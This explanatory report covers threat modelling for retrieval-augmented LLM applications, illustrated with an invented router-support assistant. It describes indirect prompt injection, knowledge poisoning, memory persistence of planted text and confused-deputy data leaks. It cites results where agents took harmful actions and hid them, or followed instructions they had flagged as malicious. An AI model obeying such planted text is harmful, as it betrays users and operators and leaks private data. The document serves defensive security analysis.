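# Threat Models for LLM Applications That Retrieve Text Written by Others

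## How a retrieval-based application works

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the input of a large language model, which then writes an answer. Without the search, the model can draw only on what it learned in training, which does not include a product released last week or a letter in a company's files. The operator can supply such information by changing the texts being searched, without retraining the model. Ward and Harguess (2025), in *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, cite industry figures that put enterprise adoption of RAG above 50% in 2024, up from 31% the year before.

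Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a search index of Wikipedia to a language model with 400 million parameters and tested the system on several tasks, including Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. The system matched the reference answer exactly on 44.5% of the questions, compared with 34.5% for T5-11B, a model with 11 billion parameters that answered without searching. They also showed that swapping the index could update the system without retraining. This makes the method attractive, but it also creates a security problem, because anyone else who can alter the indexed texts can alter the answers.

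A customer-support assistant at an invented home-router company illustrates an ordinary design. Customers type questions into a chat window, and support staff use the same assistant to draft replies. The assistant searches a public help forum, a product wiki that staff edit, emails from customers, and a restricted folder of contracts with business customers. It can display links in its answers and send email.

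### From source text to answer

The texts start out in whatever format their authors used, such as forum threads, wiki pages, messages with attachments or scanned contracts. Ingestion adds them to the store. A program fetches each item, extracts the plain text, splits it into pieces called chunks, and attaches labels such as the date and origin. The search later returns chunks rather than whole documents.

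Chunk sizes vary widely. Lewis and colleagues cut every Wikipedia article into separate blocks of 100 words, producing 21 million chunks. In OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a developers' guide to the company's hosted search service, the default is 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and neighbouring chunks share 400 of them. The overlap keeps a sentence near a cut together with its surrounding text in at least one chunk, but it also means that nearly every passage in a long file is stored twice.

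An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. An index arranges the embeddings for quick lookup. The index that Lewis and colleagues built uses an approximation to find near neighbours without comparing the query with all 21 million entries. The knowledge base is all the text the application can search. It can lag behind its sources, and OpenAI warns developers that search results may briefly still include content from a file they have removed.

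All of this happens before a customer asks a question. When one does, the application turns the question into a query, which is often worded differently from what the customer typed. OpenAI's service, for example, can shorten "I'd like to know the height of the main office building" to "primary office building height". In agentic retrieval, a feature of Microsoft's Azure AI Search, a language model reads the whole conversation and breaks the request into several narrower queries, which the system runs in parallel before merging the results.

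The retriever then ranks the chunks. It converts the query into an embedding too and scores each chunk by how close its embedding is to the query's. Many systems add a keyword score, which helps with text such as part numbers and error codes, and OpenAI lets developers set the weight of each score. A second model, called a reranker, may then compare each of the first results with the query more closely and reorder the list. Lewis and colleagues found that they didn't need a reranker, while Microsoft's pipeline reranks the results of each of the narrower queries. The application keeps the first k chunks on the list, called the top-k. Lewis and colleagues trained their system with k set to 5 or 10, and OpenAI's service returns at most 10 results by default, a limit developers can raise to as many as 50.

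The application then assembles a prompt by joining the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the top-k chunks and the question into a single text. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this arrangement, in which instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. The model produces an answer from this prompt. A simple application only displays the answer, while others pass some of the output to another program, which renders a link, queries a database or sends an email.

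Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, put the whole pipeline into a short notation. The knowledge base is D = {d1, …, dn}, where each d is a stored text (in practice, usually a chunk). The retriever R takes a query q and returns the k best matches:

R(q, D) = D_q

The generator G, which is the language model, takes the query together with those matches and produces the answer y:

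y = G(q, D_q)

The user supplies the query, other people supply the documents that the application retrieves, and the answer depends on both. A plain chatbot doesn't retrieve documents.

The 2020 system handled D_q differently from most of its descendants. In one of its two versions, the model worked out how probable an answer was given each retrieved passage separately, and then added up the results, weighting each passage by its retrieval score:

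p(y | q) ≈ Σ p(d | q) · p(y | q, d), summed over the passages d in D_q

A passage with a low retrieval score could therefore add little to the total. Arzanipour and colleagues describe a scheme that puts all k chunks into one prompt, with no such weight to limit how much any single chunk can affect the answer. The retrieved text also does not completely determine the answer. The system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer.

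### A ranking worked by hand

Suppose a customer asks the support assistant, "Can I get a refund for a router that keeps dropping the connection?" To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses embeddings with only two numbers. The first roughly represents how much a text is about technical faults, and the second how much it is about money. The query is about both, and its embedding is q = (0.8, 0.6).

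Cosine similarity, the usual measure of closeness, multiplies two vectors position by position, adds the products, and divides the sum by the lengths of both vectors. Every vector here has length 1 (for the query, 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), so the division changes nothing.

| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| d1: wiki page on refunds for faulty routers | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 |
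| d2: forum thread on dropped connections | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80 |
| d3: contract clause on a reseller's credit terms | (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 |

With k = 2, the retriever returns D_q = {d1, d2}, and the model answers from the wiki page and the forum thread. With k = 3, the contract clause would also go into the prompt. The calculation has no term for who wrote a text or who may read it. The forum thread ranked second because of its embedding, and a thread planted by an outsider would have ranked second too if it had the same embedding. Any check on authorship or permission has to happen elsewhere in the system.

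In a real example, OpenAI ranks three sentences against the question "When did we go to the moon?" The sentence that dates the first lunar landing to July 1969 has the highest cosine similarity, 65%, while a sentence about eating a moon cake has 28%. Ranking by shared words reverses the order, putting the moon cake sentence first with 40% and the lunar landing sentence last with 0%, because it shares no words with the question.

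### Retrieval without a vector index

Many applications retrieve text without storing their own embeddings. The notation still applies to them, provided one identifies what serves as D and R.

In live web search, D is whatever a search engine can reach at that moment, and R is the search engine. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes how Claude starts a search when a request seems to depend on current information. The results enter its context, the text it can read as it writes, and it may search again before it answers with citations. A simple factual question usually takes one to three searches, and a comparison ten or more. In newer versions, Claude can write and run code to filter the results before they enter its context. The developer has no ingestion step to inspect and has limited control over D, mainly through a list of web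 domains to allow or block.

For email search, D is the mailbox and R is typically the mail system's search by keyword, sender and date. Strangers can add to D at any time by sending a message.

Saved memory differs from the other sources because the model itself writes to D. In the design described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude looks through a directory of files before it starts a task, retrieves the ones that seem useful by opening them by name, and saves notes for later sessions. In Anthropic's example, a user wants help with a customer-service ticket. The model finds a file of service guidelines and another of refund policies, opens the guidelines and works from them. Because the output of one conversation can become part of D for the next, an error or a planted sentence can outlast the conversation that introduced it. Claude's search of a user's past chats is more conventional.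 According to an Anthropic help page, it uses RAG, and each search appears in the conversation as a tool call, which is a request from the model to another program.

### What a threat model contains

A threat model describes what needs protection, from whom, what those people can do, and where trusted parts of a system meet untrusted ones. MDN's *Threat modeling*, a guide for web developers, is based on four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job? A threat model can start from the software or from the data. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a NIST draft, starts from selected data and models attack and defence around it, which suits an application that works mainly with other people's text.

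Assets are the things that need protection, and adversaries are the people who might go after them. MDN advises against describing adversaries in detail because doing so biases the analysis. It is more useful to record their capabilities. Arzanipour and colleagues sort adversaries by whether they can see inside the system or only query it, and by whether they already know some of its training data or stored documents. That gives four types, from the outsider who knows nothing to the insider who knows a lot. Neither criterion covers who can write to D, which is often the decisive capability in a retrieval application. Vassilev and colleagues call this capability resource control, the ability to modify documents or web pages that the model will take in at run time. They list it separately from query access, the ability to put questions to the system, and a person may have either one without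 the other.

A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a party or component the operator trusts less to one it trusts more. The boundary still exists when the data comes from an employee. Ward and Harguess distinguish outside attackers from insiders, including those who unknowingly upload a compromised document. Their outside attacker must complete reconnaissance, preparation and discovery of the system before any poisoning can start, while an insider can skip those steps.

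Security people usually state the harm as a loss of one of three properties.

NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* adopts US law's definition of integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". This definition fits retrieval applications awkwardly, because a false forum post can make an answer wrong without modifying or destroying any existing record. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore consider integrity to be under attack whenever something pushes the system to produce, retrieve or act on content the attacker chose.

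Availability means that people can use the system when they need it. For Xu and colleagues, attacks on availability include those that make the assistant refuse or fail to answer legitimate questions, so a support assistant can lose availability while every server is running normally.

Confidentiality means that information reaches only those with a right to it. It can be lost without a verbatim leak. Arzanipour and colleagues point out that someone who can find out that a medical assistant's knowledge base holds a certain diagnosis may have learned something about a named patient.

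### The support assistant as a threat model

For the router company, a first draft of the threat model starts with who can write to each source and who may read it.

| Source | Who can write to it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Public help forum | Anyone who registers | Anyone |
| Product wiki | Staff | Staff and customers |
| Incoming customer emails | Anyone with the support address | Support staff |
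| Contracts folder | Legal and sales staff | Legal staff and named account managers |

The assets include the contract terms and the personal details in customers' emails. The company may also want to hide that it has a contract with a particular firm. Customers rely on getting an answer and on it being right, since they act on it. The authority to send email in the company's name is also an asset, as is the trust that leads a customer to click a link because the company's assistant displayed it.

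Two of the four sources accept text from strangers, and the assistant needs both because customers describe their problems there. That text crosses one trust boundary when the company ingests it and another when it enters the prompt beside the operator's instructions. If the model's output then triggers an email, the outside text may have influenced what the company sends and to whom. Text also crosses a less visible trust boundary when an employee pastes a fix from the forum into the wiki.

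The contracts pose the opposite risk, which is that the assistant could reveal text to people who aren't allowed to read it. The contracts folder has an access control list (ACL), which records which users or groups may read a document, but the assistant can search the folder on behalf of people who are not on the list. A customer who can't open the folder may therefore get an answer drawn from a contract by asking the assistant.

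## How the threat model differs from a chatbot's

With a plain chatbot, the user is the person most likely to cause trouble, because only the operator and the user supply text. A user who talks the model out of its rules mostly affects their own conversation. Early work on prompt injection, which means feeding a model text that overrides its operator's instructions, dealt with such users. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection in applications. Here the attacker is an outsider who puts instructions into content that the model will later read and may obey, and who never has to open the application.

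An attacker can post the text on a web page or forum and wait for a search to pick it up, or email it to a system that reads incoming mail. An attacker can also persuade a user to copy the text from a website and paste it into a chat window, which works on a plain chatbot too. With a retrieval application, the attacker doesn't need to fool a user, because the application routinely fetches text written by others.

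The table compares the router company's support assistant with the same model running as a plain chatbot, with no search and no tools.

| | Plain chatbot | Support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who can supply text | The operator and the person typing | Also anyone who registers on the forum or emails support, staff who edit the wiki, and legal and sales staff |
| Who is harmed | Mainly the person typing, sometimes the operator | Also other customers with the same question, staff who send a drafted reply, and business customers named in contracts |
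| How long the influence lasts | Until the conversation ends | Until someone finds and removes the text, along with any copy pasted into the wiki |
| What private data is in reach | The conversation, the operator's instructions, and whatever the model memorised in training | Also customers' emails and the contracts folder |
| What the system can do | Write text | Also display links and send email in the company's name |

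Greshake and colleagues tested most of these differences. They built a chat application on GPT-4 with mock tools for searching, reading and sending email, looking up an address book and saving notes. They also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, using web pages stored on their own machines so that no planted text reached the public. The model followed the planted instructions, usually for the rest of the session. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but not when similar prompts arrived in a web page. In a test of saved notes, the model stored part of the planted text, behaved normally after the researchers reset it, and followed the planted instructions again when the user asked it to read its notes.

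These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible, but they used prepared content on an early 2023 model, and the researchers report no success rates. In one test, text planted in a software package influenced a code-completion tool, but the effect was much weaker inside larger programs.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

This problem resembles an older one, SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a web form and the site's database runs it as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command.

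David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, warns against treating the two attacks as alike. It argues that parameterised queries work because a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. If a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, the model that scores the CV receives it in the same form as the recruiter's own instructions. Engineers who know SQL injection may expect a complete fix, but David C thinks there's a good chance that there will never be one. He advises readers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

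Developers use special markers to show the model which parts of a prompt come from the operator, the user or a tool such as a search. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer an explanation for why the labels fail. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from a model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. When they then tested text whose style and label disagreed, the classifier's answer mostly followed the style. It identified text that sounded like a user's request as the user's, even when the label marked it as tool output.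 The degree of confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) send out private data, the success rate was 2% where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that no amount of training can remove the problem completely. A language model turns every token into a list of numbers, and a given token gets the same list whether the operator or a stranger wrote it. Imagine a detector that must decide from the model's internal representation whether a piece of text is trusted, when both answers are equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate it can achieve is

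P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the representations of trusted and untrusted text lie. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the best possible detector is wrong 1% of the time.

The proof doesn't fully support the paper's main claim. A token's first representation obviously overlaps between authors, but the model then combines each token with its position and surroundings, and Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that these later representations also overlap. Their security property is also narrower than the everyday problem. It requires the model to make the same decisions about refusals, tools and memory however an outsider encodes a given message, so a model that obeyed every planted instruction in every encoding would satisfy it. The paper's list of exceptions may be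 more useful to a designer. For example, the result doesn't apply when a separate program outside the model decides which tools may run.

Even if perfect separation is impossible, the failure rate could be low enough to be acceptable. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each attacker controlled part of one email, file, web page or similar source. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. About 3% of attempts succeeded. Every model failed sometimes, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

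Dziemian and colleagues treat these attack success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants could read the preceding conversation and knew which action to target. A real attacker would have to discover both. But the rates are per attempt, and successes continued at a roughly steady rate as attempts increased. At a 0.5% success rate, a hundred independent attempts would produce at least one success about 39% of the time.

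Other tests give quite different figures. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents, a language model judged 19.6% of attacked runs compromised, and an automated check found 15.4%. More capable models weren't reliably safer. GPT-5 failed in 26.3% of runs and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%.

Some recent models do far better. Gray Swan, the firm that ran the competition, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by giving attackers 15 attempts. They succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. In 129 browser scenarios, no attack worked. Anthropic calls another of its models, Mythos 5.1, its most robust to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. This progress makes a successful attack on the router company less likely. But zero successes in 129 trials is compatible with a true rate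 of about 2%, and attackers, unlike test designers, can keep looking for a case that works. An operator can use these figures to estimate risk, but they don't provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests comparing prompt injection to an older problem, the confused deputy, rather than to SQL injection. The problem arises when someone who lacks a program's authority gets the program to use it on their behalf. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

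Tymshare's customers used a compiler that let them name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and which also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

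Hardy finds fault with the obvious repairs. Refusing all output to that directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. If the compiler refused only the billing file, someone would have to update the list of protected files whenever a new sensitive one appeared. He attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence to write in the directory, with no way to specify which to use for a particular file. His remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A user could then pass the compiler only references they already held, and nobody outside the company held one for the billing file.

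The support assistant has the same weakness. It has the company's authority to search the contracts folder and send email, and it acts for whoever is asking. When it answers a customer's question from a contract, it uses the company's authority for someone who doesn't have that authority. This can happen without any planted text. Text planted in a forum post adds a third party, since whoever wrote the post isn't using the assistant.

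The assistant is harder to protect than the compiler in one respect, because it receives the question, the forum thread and the operator's instructions as one text, whereas the compiler received the file name as a separate item to which engineers could attach a permission. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends that designers limit the damage with ordinary code outside the model. When a model can call tools, he advises them to assume the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to those tools.

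He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the router company's assistant would lose access to the contracts and the ability to send email as soon as a forum thread entered the prompt. That would be safe, but the assistant would be much less useful to the company. Most support questions lead to the forum or to a customer's email, so a member of staff would have to send those replies.

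### What an adversary can see and what an adversary can write

The confused deputy problem depends on who lacks which authority, so a threat model needs to describe the people around the system. Arzanipour and colleagues classify adversaries by their access to the model and their knowledge of the data. Model access can include the retriever's weights or the stored embeddings, and an adversary may already know some of the data because it leaked or overlaps with a public dataset.

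Arzanipour and colleagues name four types of adversary, based on whether they have access to the system's internals and whether they know some of its data. The Unaware Observer, who has neither, is the weakest, and the Aware Insider, who has both, is the strongest. Two types fall between these: the Aware Observer, who knows some of the data but sees only answers, and the Unaware Insider, who sees the internals but doesn't know the data. Arzanipour and colleagues don't rank these two because the order depends on what the adversary wants.

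The scheme suits attacks on confidentiality. In the game that the paper uses to define membership inference (working out from a system's answers whether a given document is in its knowledge base), for instance, what matters is what the adversary can observe and what they knew beforehand. It fits knowledge poisoning much less well. This is the placing of false or harmful text in the knowledge base so that the search will find it and it will affect answers. Arzanipour and colleagues define poisoning separately, as an addition to the knowledge base D:

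D′ = D ∪ D_poi

Here D_poi is the set of planted documents, and the attack succeeds if the retriever returns at least one of them for the attacker's target query. The definition assumes that the adversary can add documents, which is the capability missing from both axes.

Four people around the router company show how much this matters.

| Person | Type | What they can write |
|---|---|---|
| Customer who has only used the chat window | Unaware Observer | Forum threads and emails to support |
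| Business customer with a copy of its own contract | Aware Observer | Forum threads and emails to support |
| Contractor who maintains the index but can't open the sources | Unaware Insider | Possibly embeddings and labels |
| Auditor with read-only access to the whole system | Aware Insider | Nothing through the audit account |

For poisoning, the ranking is nearly reversed. The supposedly weakest adversary can put text in front of the model by registering on a forum, while the auditor, who belongs to the strongest type, can't change anything. The two axes, seeing the internals and knowing the data, still matter because they help a poisoner write text that the search will rank highly, but they don't determine whether someone can attempt the attack.

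A third axis, for write access, would fix this. It needs more than two values, because some people can only add their own items, as on the forum, while others can change or delete what colleagues wrote, as on the wiki. The definition of poisoning covers only additions, so it excludes an employee who quietly removes the warning from a wiki page. Under that definition, an attack also succeeds once the search returns the planted document, even if the model then ignores it.

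People with no bad intentions can also have write access, such as the unwitting insiders Ward and Harguess describe, and a classification of adversaries by knowledge or motive would omit them. Ward and Harguess describe the outside attacker as having to get past perimeter defences, through an insecure upload page or a legitimate channel. At the router company, the legitimate channel is open to everyone, so the attacker has no perimeter to cross.

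### Where attacks begin and where defences sit

In their survey, Xu and colleagues sort the research by where an attack first acts. They identify four attack surfaces along the path from stored text to answer, match each with a layer of defence at the same place, and assign every paper to one main category. Provenance, in the first row below, means a record of where a text came from, who could change it and how it was processed.

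| Attack surface | Attack papers | Matching defence layer | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored text, before retrieval | 42 | Provenance, integrity checks and clean-up | 4 |
| The retrieval step | 5 | Hardened retrieval, such as filtering the results | 12 |
| Retrieved text in the prompt | 1 | Isolating passages and making generation more robust | 21 |
| Protected text that the system may reveal | 16 | Access control and privacy measures | 19 |

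That makes 64 papers mainly about attacks and 56 mainly about defences. Another 15 are mainly about evaluation, for a total of 135.

Xu and colleagues also separate fixed from open-ended targets. An attacker with a fixed target knows in advance which question or record to attack. At the router company, the target might be the answer to one question about refunds, or whether a contract with a certain firm exists. An attacker with an open-ended target wants to influence the answers to whatever customers ask about a router model over the coming months, or to collect as many unknown contract clauses as possible. Of the 64 attack papers, 31 have open-ended targets, compared with only 2 of the 56 defence papers. Only 1 of the 15 evaluation papers centres on them. A defence that protects a fixed list of test questions may do little to protect the new questions customers ask.

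The survey's count of 42 attacks against 4 defences at the first stage may not match the proportions in the whole field, because Xu and colleagues selected papers for variety. They searched five scholarly databases for work made public between May 2020 and April 2026 and retrieved 17,256 records, of which 8,262 remained after they removed duplicates. A language model screened the titles and abstracts, the researchers merged different versions of the same work, and the model then screened the full texts, which left 552 eligible works. Experts chose 132 of these as representative, requiring each to contribute something distinct, such as a new mechanism, setting or finding. Following up citations added three more, for a total of 135.

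The table also puts each paper in only one category, which might mislead a reader into thinking that hardly anyone studies indirect prompt injection. An attack that plants a document containing instructions is counted under stored text because it acts there first, even though it does its harm once the document is in the prompt. Xu and colleagues name five such papers. The only attack paper left under retrieved text in the prompt is the one by Greshake and colleagues.

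Later defences may still stop some of the 38 attacks, since a filter on search results can catch a document planted months earlier. Xu and colleagues raise a stronger concern, that many of these later defences look for text that seems out of place, while recent attacks use fluent text that fits in with its surroundings. A record of who wrote each text is more valuable when planted text looks like everything else, but only four papers study this kind of defence. The 21 papers on the prompt stage may be less reassuring than they look, since few defences in the survey were tested against an attacker who knew how they worked.

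In *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 152 papers and found that data poisoning was the largest topic, at 28.4%, with general defence frameworks at 14.9% and privacy preservation at 10.4%. They conclude that the field concentrates heavily on attacks, whereas Xu and colleagues' selection has almost equal numbers of attack and defence papers. Poisoning ranks first in both surveys, so that finding is more solid than any exact ratio.

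Paper counts show what researchers have chosen to study, and a nearly empty category can be a sign that more work is needed. They are a poor measure of risk, which depends on how often an attack happens and how much damage it does. Poisoning is convenient to study because a researcher can add documents to a public dataset and measure the effect without anyone's permission, while a leak from a company's contracts folder may never be published. Few papers cover ordinary precautions, either. If the router company already moderates its forum and logs every change to its wiki, it has defences at the stage where the survey found only four.

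## Data sources: who can write what the system reads

Operators can limit who changes the text an assistant searches, for example by moderating a forum or logging wiki edits. They have far more control over some sources than others, so a threat model should record who can write to each source, whether anyone checks the changes, and how soon a change reaches the model. The table sorts sources into seven classes on that basis. It describes common arrangements, and a given company's may be stricter or looser.

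| Class of source | Who can write to it | Who reviews a change | How soon it reaches the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | Anyone with a website | Nobody on the operator's behalf | Once a search engine has revisited the page, or at once if the assistant opens the page itself |
| Public platforms with user contributions | Anyone with an account | Moderators, usually after publication | At the next ingestion run or search |
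| Inbound messages | Anyone who knows the address | Usually nobody, apart from spam filters | On arrival |
| Partner feeds | The partner's staff and the partner's own suppliers | The partner, under its own rules | On a schedule, often nightly |
| Shared internal documents | Most staff, and often contractors | Usually nobody before the change is live | At the next ingestion run |
| Tightly edited records | A few named people | A second person, before publication | After approval and the next ingestion run |
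| Memory that the assistant writes | The model, influenced by whatever it has read | Nobody, unless the user opens the saved notes | In the next conversation |

One website can belong to several classes. A shop's product page may carry the manufacturer's description above reviews by strangers. An operator who limits web search to a list of approved domains therefore lets in text from everyone who can post on those domains.

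Inbound messages have the fewest restrictions on who can write them and the shortest delay before the system reads them. At the router company, a stranger's email can enter a prompt minutes after it arrives, before any employee has read it.

A company that uses a partner's feed relies on the partner to check the text. For example, a distributor might send the router company a nightly list of compatible modems, with a column for free-text notes. The distributor may promise in its contract that the list is accurate, but the company can't tell whether a note came from the distributor's engineers or from a retailer who filled in a web form.

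### Why "internal" does not mean "trusted"

People usually call a document internal because of where the company stores it or who may read it, so an internal document can still contain text written by outsiders. When an employee pastes a fix from a forum into the wiki, the wiki's history attributes the stranger's text to the employee. Staff also save customers' attachments to shared folders and type up what callers told them. The contracts folder contains clauses drafted by the other side's lawyers.

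Write access inside a company is also often broad. If every employee and contractor can edit the wiki, an attacker needs only one stolen password to edit it too. Strict limits on who can read a source don't imply strict limits on who can write to it. For example, a company may let only managers read its sales notes but let several automated tools add to them.

The router company could separate wiki pages that a named employee has checked from pages that nobody has checked, and let the assistant rely on the checked pages when it quotes a refund policy or drafts an email. A more cautious rule would give each document the trust level of the least trusted person whose words it may contain. Applied strictly, that rule would give most of the wiki the same trust level as the forum, which would make the label useless.

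### Instructions planted on public web pages

Attackers can write to the open web, but until recently there was little evidence of how often anyone plants instructions there. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The sample covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

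The researchers began with phrases from published attacks and research, then swapped in synonyms until they had 3,963 phrases. A string-matching algorithm searched for them all at once and found 27,860 matches. More than half were false alarms, such as tutorials, code samples and news articles about prompt injection. The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, which catalogue internet-connected computers, for sites that Common Crawl might have missed. That added 3,346 matches.

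To check the matches, they grouped those with the same phrase, surrounding text and position on the page, so that a reviewer could judge each group as a whole. Two reviewers split the matches and judged whether the text worked as an instruction to a machine or merely described one. They inspected representative pages in a browser and went through the unresolved cases one by one. They then compared their judgements on 200 random entries from each share and settled disagreements by discussion.

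This left 15,387 confirmed injections on 11,722 pages. The reviewers accepted every match in an HTTP header, the technical information that a web server sends ahead of a page, without further inspection. Headers account for 7,887 of the injections, so slightly more than half of the total depends on this rule. The rule is reasonable because such a phrase has no ordinary purpose in a header.

The total isn't a measure of prevalence, since Censys and Shodan supplied only pages that already matched. In Common Crawl alone, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. They came from 285 hosts. Most were the work of the people running the sites:

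| Who placed the instruction | Injections in Common Crawl | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site operators | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| People posting listings, such as job adverts | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| People commenting on forums, blogs or social media | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

For a company that runs a forum, the number of affected hosts is more informative than the number of injections, because a site operator can put the same header on thousands of pages with one setting, while a commenter usually affects one page at a time. Commenters produced less than 2% of the injections but reached 81 of the 285 affected hosts.

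Much of this text is a protest against automated data collection. The researchers labelled each injection in the full set with one or more purposes. They counted 8,894 attempts to disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce nonsense. They also counted 4,093 attempts to stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, 3,096 to make AI visitors reveal themselves, and 1,521 to promote a product, source or job candidate. Only 13 were attempts to extract private data, but these mainly targeted customer-support assistants, which may have access to customer records.

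Grouping injections that shared most of their words produced 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of the injections. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that defenders could achieve a lot by recognising these few templates. That would work against copied text, but an attacker targeting a particular company can easily write something new.

About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as headers, comments in the code and metadata. The other 4,608 were in elements that a browser can display, but when the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, only 236 were visible. Styling hid 2,703, and most of the rest had disappeared from the page. A moderator who reads posts on screen would therefore miss most of the instructions, but the model may still receive them, depending on how the application extracts text.

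The instructions also tend to persist. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that copy. Injection rates were lowest on the 10,000 most popular sites and rose sharply beyond rank 100,000, so an assistant is more likely to encounter an injection when an obscure question leads it to an obscure site.

### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues then tested how models respond to these pages. They drew 100 distinct injections at random, took one page containing each, and asked 13 models to summarise each page. Every model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials, and the researchers checked each response by hand.

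| What the model received | Followed the planted instruction | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text with the markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, including tags and comments | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest compliance rate, 8%, came from the three smallest models reading plain text. In the same format, the larger open models and the closed-source ones complied between 2.4% and 3.4% of the time. The researchers think markup helps a model detect that text is hidden or out of place, whereas in plain text the instruction looks like any other sentence.

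HTML and raw responses are long, and some models ran out of room before they could answer. These errors make the two formats look safer than they are. The snapshot is a fairer comparison because it caused few errors, and its compliance rate was still only 1.1%. Plain text leaves out headers, so it did not include any sampled instruction that appeared only in a header. The compliance rate for the instructions it did include could be higher than 3.9%.

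The closed-source models flagged the planted instruction in about a quarter of their trials, compared with 5% for the smallest models. But in six cases across the experiment, a model identified the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway.

These trials measure how models respond to text that happens to be on the web, most of it fixed strings aimed at any crawler. The contestants Dziemian and colleagues recruited were trying to make a particular model take a particular action. The low rates here are therefore weak evidence about how often a determined attacker would succeed. The models also had no tools, so the trials don't measure how often a planted instruction would lead a model to send an email or make a purchase.

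### What keyword searches miss

Google (2026) published a similar scan in April. Its researchers searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl for known attack phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each suspicious passage fitted its surroundings, and reviewed the remaining cases by hand. They found pranks, attempts at search promotion, notices to keep AI agents away, and some harmless requests about how to summarise a page. A few injections aimed to steal data, and others to delete a user's files. Most of the malicious ones looked like experiments by individual site owners, without the more advanced methods that security researchers had already published.

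Google also reports that detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no counts, so the rise could be a few dozen pages or several thousand. Three months is too short to establish a trend, although Google expects both the number and quality of attacks to grow.

The two scans agree, but both use Common Crawl and begin with the same step. Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login and most social media, which Google plans to study separately. A site can also show planted text only to visitors it recognises as AI agents and serve an ordinary page to everyone else, including Common Crawl's crawler.

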